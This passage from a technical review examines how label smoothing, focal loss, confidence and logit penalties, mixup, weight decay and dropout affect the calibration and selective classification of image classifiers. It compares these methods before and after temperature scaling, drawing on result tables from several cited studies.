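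Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet with several smoothing strengths. They kept the rest of the recipe fixed and left out mixup and CutMix, which also soften the labels. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks had to answer every image. But as coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon became worse than the ordinary ones. At an allowed risk of 1%, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage.

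The table shows each network's error rate when it answered between 16% and 19% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The percentage answered varies slightly between networks because Xia and colleagues set the threshold on a larger collection that also included sketches.

| α | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 2.3% |

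For the ResNet-50, the common setting α = 0.1 doubled the number of confident mistakes, from 93 to 187. This difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images. Label smoothing also increased confident mistakes for the transformer at every strength, but the effect was smaller.

Xia and colleagues found the same problem in networks that label every pixel of a street scene. In one scene, both the ordinary and the smoothed network misclassified part of the pavement as road. The ordinary network's predictions for those pixels were quite uncertain, whereas the smoothed network's were extremely confident. A car that slowed down only when predictions were uncertain would not have slowed down if it had used the smoothed network.

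This is surprising because smoothing the targets does not change their order. If one class has a true probability of 0.9 on one image and 0.6 on another, its smoothed target is still higher on the first. A network that learned the smoothed targets perfectly would rank its predictions correctly. Xia and colleagues therefore look at what smoothing does while the network's fit is imperfect.

Let pₖ be the predicted probability of class k for some image and qₖ its true probability. The derivatives of the expected loss with respect to the logit of class k are

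ordinary: pₖ − qₖ

smoothed: pₖ − (1 − α)qₖ − α/K

The smoothed derivative is larger by α(qₖ − 1/K). Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative, so a larger derivative means more downward pressure. For the class the network predicts, qₖ is the chance that the prediction is right. If e is the chance of an error, the extra downward pressure on the top logit is

α(1 − e − 1/K)

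Suppose a network with 1,000 classes has a confidence of 0.9 on two images, but its chance of an error is 5% on the first and 50% on the second. With α = 0.1, label smoothing puts an extra downward pressure of 0.095 on the first image's top logit and 0.050 on the second's. The pressure is almost twice as strong on the more reliable prediction, so the less reliable one can end up with the higher confidence.

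The argument concerns the direction of individual training steps and does not prove where training will end. But it implies that, among images with the same confidence, a smoothed network's wrong predictions should have higher top logits than its right ones. Xia and colleagues found this on new images in all three kinds of network, though less clearly in the vision transformer and the street-scene network. In the ordinary ResNet-50, right and wrong predictions had similar top logits.

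They suggest that smoothing may explain why some very accurate public networks are poor at selective classification, since many of those networks used it. Smoothing cannot be the whole explanation, because the three recipes that ranked predictions best in Galil and colleagues' collection also listed it, though they differed in many other ways.

### Repairing the ranking with logit normalisation

The higher top logits on wrong predictions offer a way to repair the ranking. Softmax cannot use them, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva had tested on many public networks, instead scores a prediction by its largest logit divided by the overall size of the logits:

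score = max vₖ / (Σₖ |vₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here vₖ is the logit of class k, and p is a whole number from 1 to 8, chosen on held-out images to give the best ranking. With p = 2, the logits (4, 1, 1) score 0.94 and the logits (6, 3, 3) score 0.82, although both give a softmax confidence of 0.91. The prediction with the higher top logit gets the lower score, which is the right adjustment for a smoothed network.

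Xia and colleagues prove that the score falls in this way whenever all the logits are positive and not all equal. Real logits can be negative, but the large positive ones dominate the result. In their experiments, normalisation greatly improved selective classification for smoothed networks and brought the transformer and the street-scene network close to the ordinary ones. It made little difference to ordinary networks, whose top logits don't help predict errors at a given confidence.

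Someone who downloads a smoothed network can therefore recover much of the lost ranking without retraining it. However, choosing p requires labelled held-out images, and the resulting score is not a probability, so a user who also needs calibrated confidence has to fit a second correction to convert it into one.

### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

Most people choose a network's settings by validation loss or accuracy before they consider any post-hoc correction. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues argue that this order loses performance, because the epoch with the lowest loss before correction minimises neither refinement error nor calibration error.

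Their alternative is to fit a temperature after every epoch, keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling, and calibrate that network once training ends. This gave a lower test loss across several architectures and kinds of data. They also prove that, for a simplified form of logistic regression, calibration error and refinement error are minimised at different regularisation strengths.

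The same procedure can be used to choose any training setting, including α. On Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, it would have changed the choice from the smoothed network to the ordinary one. The loss after temperature scaling slightly overstates refinement error, because one temperature cannot remove every kind of miscalibration. But it is the right loss to minimise for someone who plans to use only temperature scaling.

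A better correction might narrow the difference between smoothed and ordinary networks. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of post-hoc methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each using one trained model's predictions on one dataset. They judged each method by how much it improved a proper loss, because this also counts any damage to the network's ability to tell classes apart. By this standard, the histogram binning that Guo and colleagues applied to ImageNet failed, since it raised the NLL from 0.90 to 1.45.

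Smooth correction curves did better than binning across the benchmark. Binning gives many different predictions the same confidence, which can add refinement error. With many classes, methods designed to adjust all class probabilities together were essential. General-purpose learning methods such as boosted decision trees were competitive only when their design took calibration into account.

The benchmark uses networks as given and does not compare those trained with label smoothing to those trained without it. Only 41 of its experiments use images, and most of its data are tabular. Still, its results suggest that a smooth correction curve more flexible than a single temperature is worth trying on a network trained with label smoothing. Berta and colleagues fit every correction to the probabilities, which do not contain the overall level of the logits, so these corrections cannot fix the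 problem that logit normalisation fixes.

### When label smoothing is still worth using

Label smoothing needs no calibration set, which matters when labelled images are scarce, because images held back for calibration can't be used for training. Manokhin and Grønhaug raise this problem for tabular data, where they also found that post-hoc calibration could make strong models worse. If no images can be held back and the network is expected to be overconfident, mild smoothing may well give better calibration than doing nothing.

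Label smoothing saves less held-out data than it seems to, because the best α varies between datasets and finding it also takes held-out images. Guo and colleagues point out that the images used to choose training settings can also be used to fit the temperature. Wang and colleagues varied the number of held-out images between 1,000 and 5,000 and found that a small set was enough for temperature scaling to reach a low ECE. Ordinary training gave a lower ECE than smoothing at every size. Without held-out images, a user has to guess α and cannot check whether the network has become underconfident.

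A better reason to use smoothing is that it can raise accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do. Smoothing raised accuracy by about a percentage point in Park and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, but Wang and colleagues' smaller networks gained little or nothing. If a classifier must label every image, one fewer mistake per hundred may matter more than a slightly lower ECE. If it can pass most images to a person, the experiments of Xia and colleagues favour ordinary training, or smoothing followed by logit normalisation.

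## Focal loss, entropy penalties and other changes to the loss

Label smoothing limits confidence by changing the training targets, while other regularisers keep targets of 0 and 1 and change the loss. Some give less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, some penalise confident outputs, and some penalise miscalibration directly. Most lower ECE before temperature scaling, but the results after scaling are mixed, even for focal loss, the best known of them.

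### How focal loss works

Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection, where some classes are far more common than others. If p is the probability that the network gives to the true class, the loss is

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger γ shrinks the loss on images where p is already high.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy (γ = 0) | Focal loss (γ = 3) | Gradient relative to cross-entropy |
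|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 1.679 | 1.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.087 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.000006 | 0.0005 |

Cross-entropy is about 14 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.95. For focal loss with γ = 3, the ratio is about 13,500, so images with p = 0.95 have almost no influence on training.

The last column comes from a result of Mukhoti and colleagues. They proved that the gradient of focal loss with respect to the last layer's weights is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

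g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

For γ = 3, this factor is above 1 when p is below about 0.25 and falls quickly after that. Focal loss therefore raises confidence faster than cross-entropy at first and much more slowly later. This fits the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which the focal-loss networks' weights grew more slowly late in training. Focal loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so it slows the growth of the logits without the limit that label smoothing sets.

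Mukhoti and colleagues also relate focal loss to entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities. Entropy is H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes have the same. For γ of at least 1, (1 − p)^γ is never less than 1 − γp. Multiplying both by −log p gives

focal loss ≥ −log p − γ(−p log p) ≥ cross-entropy − γH

The last step holds because −p log p is one of the terms in H, and none of them is negative. Focal loss is thus an upper bound on cross-entropy minus a reward for entropy. But the bound is loose. At p = 0.95 and γ = 3, the middle expression is −0.095, while the loss is almost zero. The inequality may explain why focal loss lowers confidence, but it does not prove that minimising the loss maximises entropy.

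Horowitz and Gal point out that focal loss, like label smoothing, is not a proper loss. The resulting bias in the predicted probabilities can be large. Suppose there are two classes, and 90% of a group of similar images belong to one of them. The expected focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of about 0.65. With γ = 1, the minimum is at about 0.77, and label smoothing with α = 0.1 would put it at 0.86.

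Mukhoti and colleagues reply that the bias disappears when each image has one certain label, because the loss is then lowest at p = 1. This is true of any single training image, but a network that gives similar images similar outputs cannot fit them perfectly when their labels conflict, and focal loss then favours underconfidence. Like label smoothing, focal loss can improve raw calibration by offsetting the network's overconfidence.

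### Focal loss before and after temperature scaling

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks with γ fixed at 1, 2 and 3, and found that 3 gave the best calibration. Much higher values stop training too early. With γ = 7, the gradient is already below 5% of the cross-entropy gradient when the network assigns the correct class a probability of only 0.5.

They also proposed a schedule that sets γ separately for each image at each training step. It uses γ = 5 when the true class's predicted probability is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. The aim is to enlarge the gradient on images that the network gets badly wrong and shrink it on the rest. The schedule differs little from a constant γ = 3. At a probability of 0.1, for example, the gradient factor is 1.35 instead of 1.29. After temperature scaling, the schedule had the lower ECE for five of nine image networks and the constant for four.

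The table compares the schedule with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy, raw | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Focal, raw | Focal, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 17.52% | 3.42% | 4.50% | 2.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 19.05% | 4.43% | 8.56% | 4.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 15.33% | 2.88% | 3.03% | 1.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 20.98% | 4.27% | 3.73% | 1.31% |
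| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.35% | 1.35% | 1.55% | 0.95% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 15.32% | 5.48% | 1.76% | 1.76% |

Focal loss still had a lower ECE after temperature scaling in all nine image comparisons, including three more on CIFAR-10. Its error rate was slightly lower than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 and up to half a percentage point higher on CIFAR-10.

The differences on CIFAR-10 after scaling are at most 0.4 points, too small to mean much individually. The Tiny-ImageNet result may not carry over to better-trained networks. The ordinary ResNet-50 was only 50% accurate there, while the one Liu and colleagues trained was 65% accurate and had a raw ECE of 3.7%. The stronger evidence comes from CIFAR-100, where focal loss had a clear advantage for three of the four networks.

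Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, tested the same trained networks again. They used 5,000 images to fit the corrections and another 5,000 to measure ECE. These are their results on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

| Training | DenseNet-121, raw | DenseNet-121, rescaled | ResNet-50, raw | ResNet-50, rescaled | ResNet-110, raw | ResNet-110, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
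| Cross-entropy | 20.90 | 4.82 | 18.14 | 6.02 | 19.76 | 5.63 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 14.54 | 5.18 | 13.36 | 5.29 | 15.35 | 4.87 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 8.40 | 4.16 | 8.60 | 4.72 | 12.10 | 5.48 |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 4.49 | 3.98 | 4.99 | 3.39 | 9.22 | 5.36 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 13.27 | 7.44 | 8.15 | 5.27 | 11.44 | 4.41 |

Raw ECE fell steadily as γ rose, but after temperature scaling most differences were small. For the DenseNet, focal loss with γ = 3 had an ECE 0.8 points lower than cross-entropy, compared with 3.0 points lower in the original measurements. For the ResNet-110, label smoothing had the lowest ECE of the five after scaling, although Mukhoti and colleagues had found it worse than cross-entropy on that network.

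The weights were the same, so these changes cannot be due to training. Vasilev and D'yakonov chose the temperature that minimised NLL, while Mukhoti and colleagues searched for the one that minimised ECE on held-out images. The smaller test set also added noise, with a floor of roughly 1% to 1.5%. An advantage of a point or two after scaling can therefore depend on how the evaluator fits the temperature.

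### The confidence penalty

The entropy reward that appears in the bound for focal loss can also be added to cross-entropy directly:

loss = cross-entropy − βH

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* credits this confidence penalty to Pereyra and colleagues (2017), who found that a strength of 0.1 worked well across tasks.

The penalty and label smoothing both pull the output towards a uniform distribution, but the strength of the pull varies differently. Suppose the true class has probability p, its logit is higher than each of the others by d, and the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. Cross-entropy pushes the true class's logit up with a gradient of 1 − p. The confidence penalty pushes it down with a gradient of

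βp(1 − p)d

With 100 classes and β = 0.1, the confidence penalty pushes down the correct class's logit with a gradient of 0.061 at p = 0.9 and only 0.004 at p = 0.996. For label smoothing with α = 0.1, the gradient is 0.099 at both. The confidence penalty's gradient therefore almost vanishes on very confident predictions, while label smoothing's stays the same.

The two gradients cancel when d = 1/(βp). For β = 0.1 and 100 classes, the gap d is about 10 and the network stops at a probability of 0.996 for the true class, compared with 0.901 under label smoothing. At the usual strengths, the confidence penalty allows much higher confidence on training images than label smoothing does.

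The two methods also treat unlikely classes differently. Label smoothing adds a term −(α/K) log pₖ for each class, which grows without limit as pₖ approaches zero. The confidence penalty's entropy term, −pₖ log pₖ, shrinks to zero. If the probability of one wrong class falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the smoothed loss rises by about 0.005, but the confidence penalty changes by less than 0.0001. A network trained with the penalty can therefore give "truck" almost no probability for an image of a frog, while label smoothing makes it keep some probability on every class.

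Neither Mukhoti and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included the confidence penalty in their comparisons, so it is harder to judge than focal loss or label smoothing.

### Penalties on the size of the logits

A more direct way to stop the logits from growing is to penalise their size. The L1 penalty adds the sum of their absolute values:

loss = cross-entropy + α Σₖ |zₖ|

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged but can change this penalty, so the penalty tends to hold the logits of the wrong classes at zero. The true class's logit then rises until the size of its cross-entropy gradient, 1 − p, equals α, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. If the network can fit each training image freely, p settles at 1 − α, as long as each wrong class has a probability below α.

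With ten classes and α = 0.05, the L1 penalty's stopping point is 0.95. Label smoothing of the same strength has a target of 0.955, so the two should have similar effects. They did in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, where raw ECE was 2.93% with the L1 penalty and 2.72% with label smoothing. These fell to 2.71% and 2.54% after temperature scaling.

The table shows their results for the L1 penalty and focal loss, averaged over five training runs of a ResNet-32.

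| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Raw ECE | After temperature scaling | After histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 3.03% | 0.72% | 0.68% |
| SVHN | L1, α = 0.01 | 95.3% | 1.85% | 1.22% | 0.73% |
| SVHN | Focal, γ = 1 | 94.8% | 1.01% | 0.80% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 6.43% | 0.95% | 0.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, α = 0.05 | 90.1% | 2.93% | 2.71% | 1.16% |
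| CIFAR-10 | Focal, γ = 3 | 87.8% | 3.00% | 1.39% | 1.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 64.6% | 19.53% | 1.35% | 1.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | L1, α = 0.01 | 63.1% | 8.07% | 3.92% | 1.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal, γ = 5 | 60.4% | 2.34% | 2.14% | 1.83% |

Both losses lowered raw ECE on every dataset, but cross-entropy had the lowest ECE after either correction. Variation between runs would not explain the differences after temperature scaling, except for focal loss on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 the L1 penalty could not be made strong enough to remove the overconfidence, because training failed at α = 0.05 and above.

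Focal loss also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about four percentage points. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues chose each strength by its raw ECE on the test images, which led them to γ = 5. At that setting, an image with p = 0.5 contributes only 14% of the gradient it would under cross-entropy, so images the network is unsure about have little effect on training. Mukhoti and colleagues used γ = 5 only for p below 0.2 and lost no accuracy on CIFAR-100.

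This difference in γ may also help explain why focal loss kept its advantage after scaling in one study and lost it in the other. The networks differed too. Mukhoti and colleagues' networks were about 77% accurate on CIFAR-100, and scaling corrected their cross-entropy versions less well, leaving ECEs of 2.9% to 4.4%. Neither study varied γ and the training recipe together, so the cause is still unclear.

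Wang and colleagues plotted the highest logits for easy and hard training images. The L1 penalty brought the two groups' logits closer together, much as label smoothing did. Focal loss did so less, which suggests that it discards less information about hard images.

### Inverse focal loss

If penalising confidence makes a network harder to correct, encouraging confidence might make it easier. Wang and colleagues first tried giving label smoothing and the L1 penalty negative strengths, but accuracy collapsed or training failed even with very small values. They then reversed the weighting in focal loss:

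inverse focal loss = −(1 + p)^γ log p

With γ = 3, the gradient of the inverse focal loss is about half the cross-entropy gradient when the predicted probability of the correct class, p, is 0.1, nearly equal to it at p = 0.5 and almost seven times as large at p = 0.95. The network therefore keeps raising its confidence on images it has already learned.

As expected, inverse focal loss increased overconfidence, and its raw ECE was usually higher than with cross-entropy. After temperature scaling, however, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with similar accuracy. It did not help on SVHN, the easiest of the three datasets. After histogram binning, it was better than cross-entropy only on CIFAR-100.

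As the loss encouraged more confidence, from focal loss with γ = 3 through cross-entropy to inverse focal loss with γ = 3, the ECE after temperature scaling first fell and then rose. Wang and colleagues concluded that the best loss depends on the dataset. If γ exceeds about 3.6 in inverse focal loss, the gradient changes sign when the predicted probability of the true class is near 0.28, so training would lower that probability.

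Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, ask how focal and inverse focal loss can both improve calibration when they weight images in opposite ways. They start from a measure of selective classification, the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error over all confidence thresholds. It is equivalent to an average loss in which each image has the weight

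−log(1 − G)

where G is the share of images with lower or equal confidence. An image at the median has a weight of 0.69, and one more confident than 99% of the others has a weight of 4.6. This resembles inverse focal loss. Zhou and colleagues argue that the order of the most confident images rarely matters, so they hold the weight constant above a chosen confidence threshold. They report that the resulting loss gave better calibration than most of the other calibration losses they tested.

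### Training on calibration error itself

Ordinary ECE changes abruptly when a prediction crosses a bin boundary or becomes correct, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Several methods therefore add a smoother substitute to the cross-entropy loss as a penalty. Soft-ECE, for example, lets each prediction belong partly to several bins.

Another substitute is the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which Aviral Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain proposed in 2018. For a batch of m training images, with confidence C and correctness A (1 or 0), its square is

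MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Cᵢ − Aᵢ)(Cⱼ − Aⱼ) k(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The function k is larger the closer two confidences are, so the penalty is large when many predictions with similar confidence err in the same direction.

Penalties on calibration error are usually computed on the training images. Once the network classifies these correctly, the penalty is lowest at a confidence of 1, so it encourages the overconfidence it was meant to prevent.

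In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, MMCE did little to improve calibration before temperature scaling. It lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 17.5% to 15.3%, but slightly raised the ECE of all four CIFAR-10 networks. After temperature scaling, MMCE had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on five of the nine image networks and a higher ECE on four. These results do not clearly support the advantage after scaling that MMCE's inventors had reported.

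Training on the Brier score lowered the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50's ECE to 6.5% before temperature scaling. The Brier score is a proper loss, so a loss need not be biased to reduce overconfidence. Its gradient shrinks faster than that of cross-entropy as p approaches 1. In a two-class problem with p = 0.95, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit is 0.0095, compared with 0.05 for cross-entropy. After temperature scaling, however, the Brier score had a lower ECE than cross-entropy for only four of the nine image networks.

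The choice of calibration penalty may matter less than how training uses it. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification (2025)* adjusts the gradient to reduce conflict between two training aims. The method still improved on ordinary training for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when its Soft-ECE penalty was replaced with MMCE, the Brier score or a penalty that compares accuracy with uncertainty.

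### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer losses work better on some architectures than on others. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling (2025)* compares two of them, UWG and MDCA, against SMART, a post-hoc method that adapts the temperature to each image, on ImageNet. UWG weights the training gradient by uncertainty, and MDCA penalises the difference between each class's average predicted probability and its frequency.

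| Network | Ordinary training | UWG | MDCA | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.65% | 1.35% | 3.58% | 0.52% |
| Vision transformer | 5.62% | 6.29% | 10.79% | 0.48% |

UWG improved the ResNet's calibration, but both training losses made the vision transformer's calibration worse. SMART brought both networks to an ECE of about 0.5%, close to the lowest that this test set can reliably measure. Focal loss can also worsen calibration, as it did compared with ordinary training on one version of CIFAR-100 in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration (2025)*. With CoAtNet, an architecture that combines convolutions and attention, a variant of isotonic regression had a lower ECE than focal loss on all three datasets tested.

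Extra losses may also be unnecessary once the temperature is right. *VOLTA (2026)* describes a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with several extra losses, and removing them did not harm the results. Removing both the learned and post-hoc temperatures raised the ECE to 3.85%, but the results varied too much for this increase to be statistically significant.

*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation (2025)* found that temperature scaling and a training loss aimed directly at calibration error gave comparable calibration in networks that label every pixel of a medical scan. The loss, like label smoothing, needs no separate calibration images.

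Horowitz and Gal made the broadest comparison after rescaling. They tested NeSCal, their method for making predictions on similar images more alike, against focal loss, label smoothing, margin-based label smoothing, MMCE, MDCA and a penalty based on accuracy and uncertainty. After temperature scaling, NeSCal had the lowest NLL in seven of eight image and tabular settings. It was least competitive on raw ECE. These results suggest that changes to training can still help after rescaling, but that raw ECE is a poor way to identify the useful ones.

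Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested label relaxation in *probly*, a software library and benchmark. Label relaxation changes the loss to avoid lowering high probabilities for the true class, which label smoothing does. With α = 0.1, it penalises a prediction only if the true class gets a probability below 0.9, so a prediction of 0.95 incurs no loss.

The benchmark measured how accuracy improves as the classifier rejects its most uncertain predictions, averaged over all rejection rates. It did not report ECE for these networks. On ImageNet, label relaxation and ordinary training both scored 0.927, while label smoothing scored 0.905. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training scored 0.993, label relaxation 0.986 and label smoothing 0.979.

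Some of these differences may arise because the benchmark ranked predictions by the entropy of all the class probabilities. Rescaling the logits can change which of two images has the higher entropy. Temperature scaling alone lowered the ImageNet score from 0.927 to 0.914, although it cannot change any predicted class. Part of label smoothing's lower score could therefore come from the scale of its logits rather than a loss of information about which images are hard.

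## Dropout, weight decay, mixup and ensembles

Regularisers can also lower confidence without replacing the cross-entropy loss. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, dropout and stochastic depth switch off parts of the network at random during training, and mixup blends the training images. Ensembling trains several networks and averages their probabilities. There is less evidence on whether these methods still help after temperature scaling than there is for label smoothing and focal loss.

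### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The logits can then grow only until a further increase costs more in penalty than it saves in cross-entropy. Take the earlier two-class network, which gives its predicted class a logit of c and the other class −c, and which is right on all training images but only 90% of test images. If the penalty is (λ/2)c², training stops where

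2 × (1 − confidence) = λc

| λ | c | Confidence | Confidence minus test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.24 | 0.989 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 1.59 | 0.960 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 1.07 | 0.894 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.815 | −0.08 |

The accuracy is 90% in every row, so accuracy would not help anyone find the best λ for calibration.

Guo and colleagues saw something similar in a 110-layer ResNet whose only other regularisers were data augmentation and batch normalisation. As they increased the weight decay, ECE kept falling well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. It rose slightly at the strongest settings, perhaps because such a large penalty interfered with training. They also noted that the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones.

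They measured only raw ECE in this experiment. In the two-class example, temperature scaling would bring the confidence to 0.9 in all four rows, so the choice of λ would no longer matter. In a real network, weight decay also changes the direction of the weights, so it could still improve calibration after scaling.

Sharpness-aware training also acts on the weights, by looking for values where small changes hardly raise the loss. It was one of the three training recipes that produced the best-calibrated vision transformers in Galil and colleagues' collection, but the other two did not use it.

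### Mixup

Mixup replaces each training image with a blend of two, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two random training images, and yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If λ is 0.7, a cat blended with a dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Training draws λ from a Beta(a, a) distribution, where a sets the strength of the mixing. The larger of the two shares averages 0.90 at a = 0.2, 0.84 at a = 0.4 and 0.75 at a = 1.

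In mixup, the target for the true class approaches 1 as λ does, so unlike label smoothing, mixup does not lower the target for an unblended image. A network that could recognise the exact proportions of every blend would therefore not learn to be underconfident on unblended images. Real networks are trained on few nearly unblended images, however, and the lower confidence they learn on blends can carry over to ordinary photographs.

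Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study what this does to calibration. These are their results for a ResNet-18:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, a = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, a = 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
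| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |

Mild mixup lowered ECE slightly, while stronger mixup (a = 1) made the networks underconfident and raised ECE well above that of ordinary training. Accuracy was nearly the same at both strengths, so it did not reveal the worse calibration. The gain from mild mixup is uncertain because the difference on CIFAR-10 is only 0.4 points, and a second table in the paper lists the CIFAR-100 mixup network with the same accuracy but an ECE of 4.7%, almost as high as with ordinary training.

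Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether mixup's calibration benefit comes from the blended images or the blended labels. They blended the images but gave each blend only the label of the image with the larger share. This did not bring the calibration benefit of full mixup, so the blended labels were an important part of it. The constant supply of new blends probably matters as well. When they trained for 1,000 epochs, the ordinary network's training loss went to zero, but the mixup networks' loss did not, and the mixup networks' ECE showed no upward trend.

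On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing with a 101-layer ResNeXt but not with a ResNet-50. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) quote ResNet-50 ECEs of 3.2% for mixup, 2.9% for a confidence penalty and 1.8% for label smoothing in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*.

Some blends also have misleading labels. A blend of two very different images may look more like a third class than like either original. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, prove that the chance of a wrong label is at least

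min(λ, 1 − λ) × D / R

where D measures the distance between the two classes and R is the largest distance between any two inputs. The risk is greatest for an even blend of distant classes. They compared ResNet-34s trained only on pairs closer together than the median with others trained only on pairs further apart, and the close pairs gave better calibration. Their method therefore blends similar images strongly and dissimilar ones weakly, which improved both accuracy and calibration.

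Researchers disagree on whether mixup still helps after temperature scaling. Bouniot and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Wang and others that temperature scaling can worsen the calibration of mixup networks. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reports that mixup still helps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, in tests that included mislabelled training images. Temperature scaling considerably improved the NLL of ordinary networks and hardly changed that of mixup networks, but the mixup networks still had the lower NLL.

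In those tests, however, temperature scaling usually changed the ordinary networks' ECE by no more than the variation between runs, whereas in Guo and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it removed most of the ECE of every modern network. The ordinary networks in the 2023 tests were therefore miscalibrated in an unusual way that a single temperature could not correct. Mislabelled images may be the reason, since a network that memorises them can become confidently wrong about some images and not others. Mixup may keep an advantage on data with many wrong labels, but this result is only weak evidence that it does so on clean data.

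### Dropout and stochastic depth in training

At each training step, dropout picks units in a layer at random and sets them to zero. The share of units dropped is called the dropout rate. At test time, the network normally runs once with every unit active and its weights scaled down to compensate.

This can stop the logits from growing. Suppose a two-class network classifies a training image correctly with 95% of the random selections of units and wrongly with the other 5%, always by a margin of size m. Its average loss on that image is

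log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.05m

which is lowest at a confidence of 0.95. Beyond that, larger logits raise the training loss. But if the network classifies the image correctly with every selection of units, there is no such limit, and the logits can keep growing as they do without dropout.

In *Impact of Noise on Calibration and Generalisation of Neural Networks*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) compared dropout with other ways of adding noise to training. They used a small fully connected network for SVHN and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For most kinds of noise, they tuned the strength and the share of training batches that received it. They chose dropout rates of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.26, applied to 55–78% of the batches. The table gives the average raw ECE over three training runs.

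| Noise in training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| Dropout | 6.5% | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| Gaussian noise added to the units | 15.5% | 4.2% | 11.6% |
| Mixup | 9.4% | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Label smoothing | 15.0% | 10.1% | 28.8% |
| Shrinking the weights and adding noise to them | 13.7% | 5.3% | 15.4% |

Dropout cut the ECE by more than half on SVHN, by about a quarter on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. It lowered the error rate on all three datasets, including from 37.9% to 31.4% on CIFAR-100.

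The large ECE with label smoothing on CIFAR-100 suggests that the network trained without noise was already underconfident there. The tuned smoothing strength, 0.18 on 96% of the batches, should lower average confidence by about 10 points. ECE rose to 28.8%, roughly as expected if the original network was underconfident by 16.9 points. If it had been overconfident by that much, smoothing would have lowered its ECE to about 7%. The CIFAR-10 figures fit the same pattern.

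Strong weight decay is a plausible cause. The tuned weight decay was 0.029 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0031 for CIFAR-100, whereas Thulasidasan and colleagues used 0.0005. On SVHN it was almost zero, and the network's ECE was close to its error rate of 17.1%, so it was about as overconfident as it could be at that error rate. Dropout therefore helped most where the network was clearly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, dropout may have helped by raising confidence.

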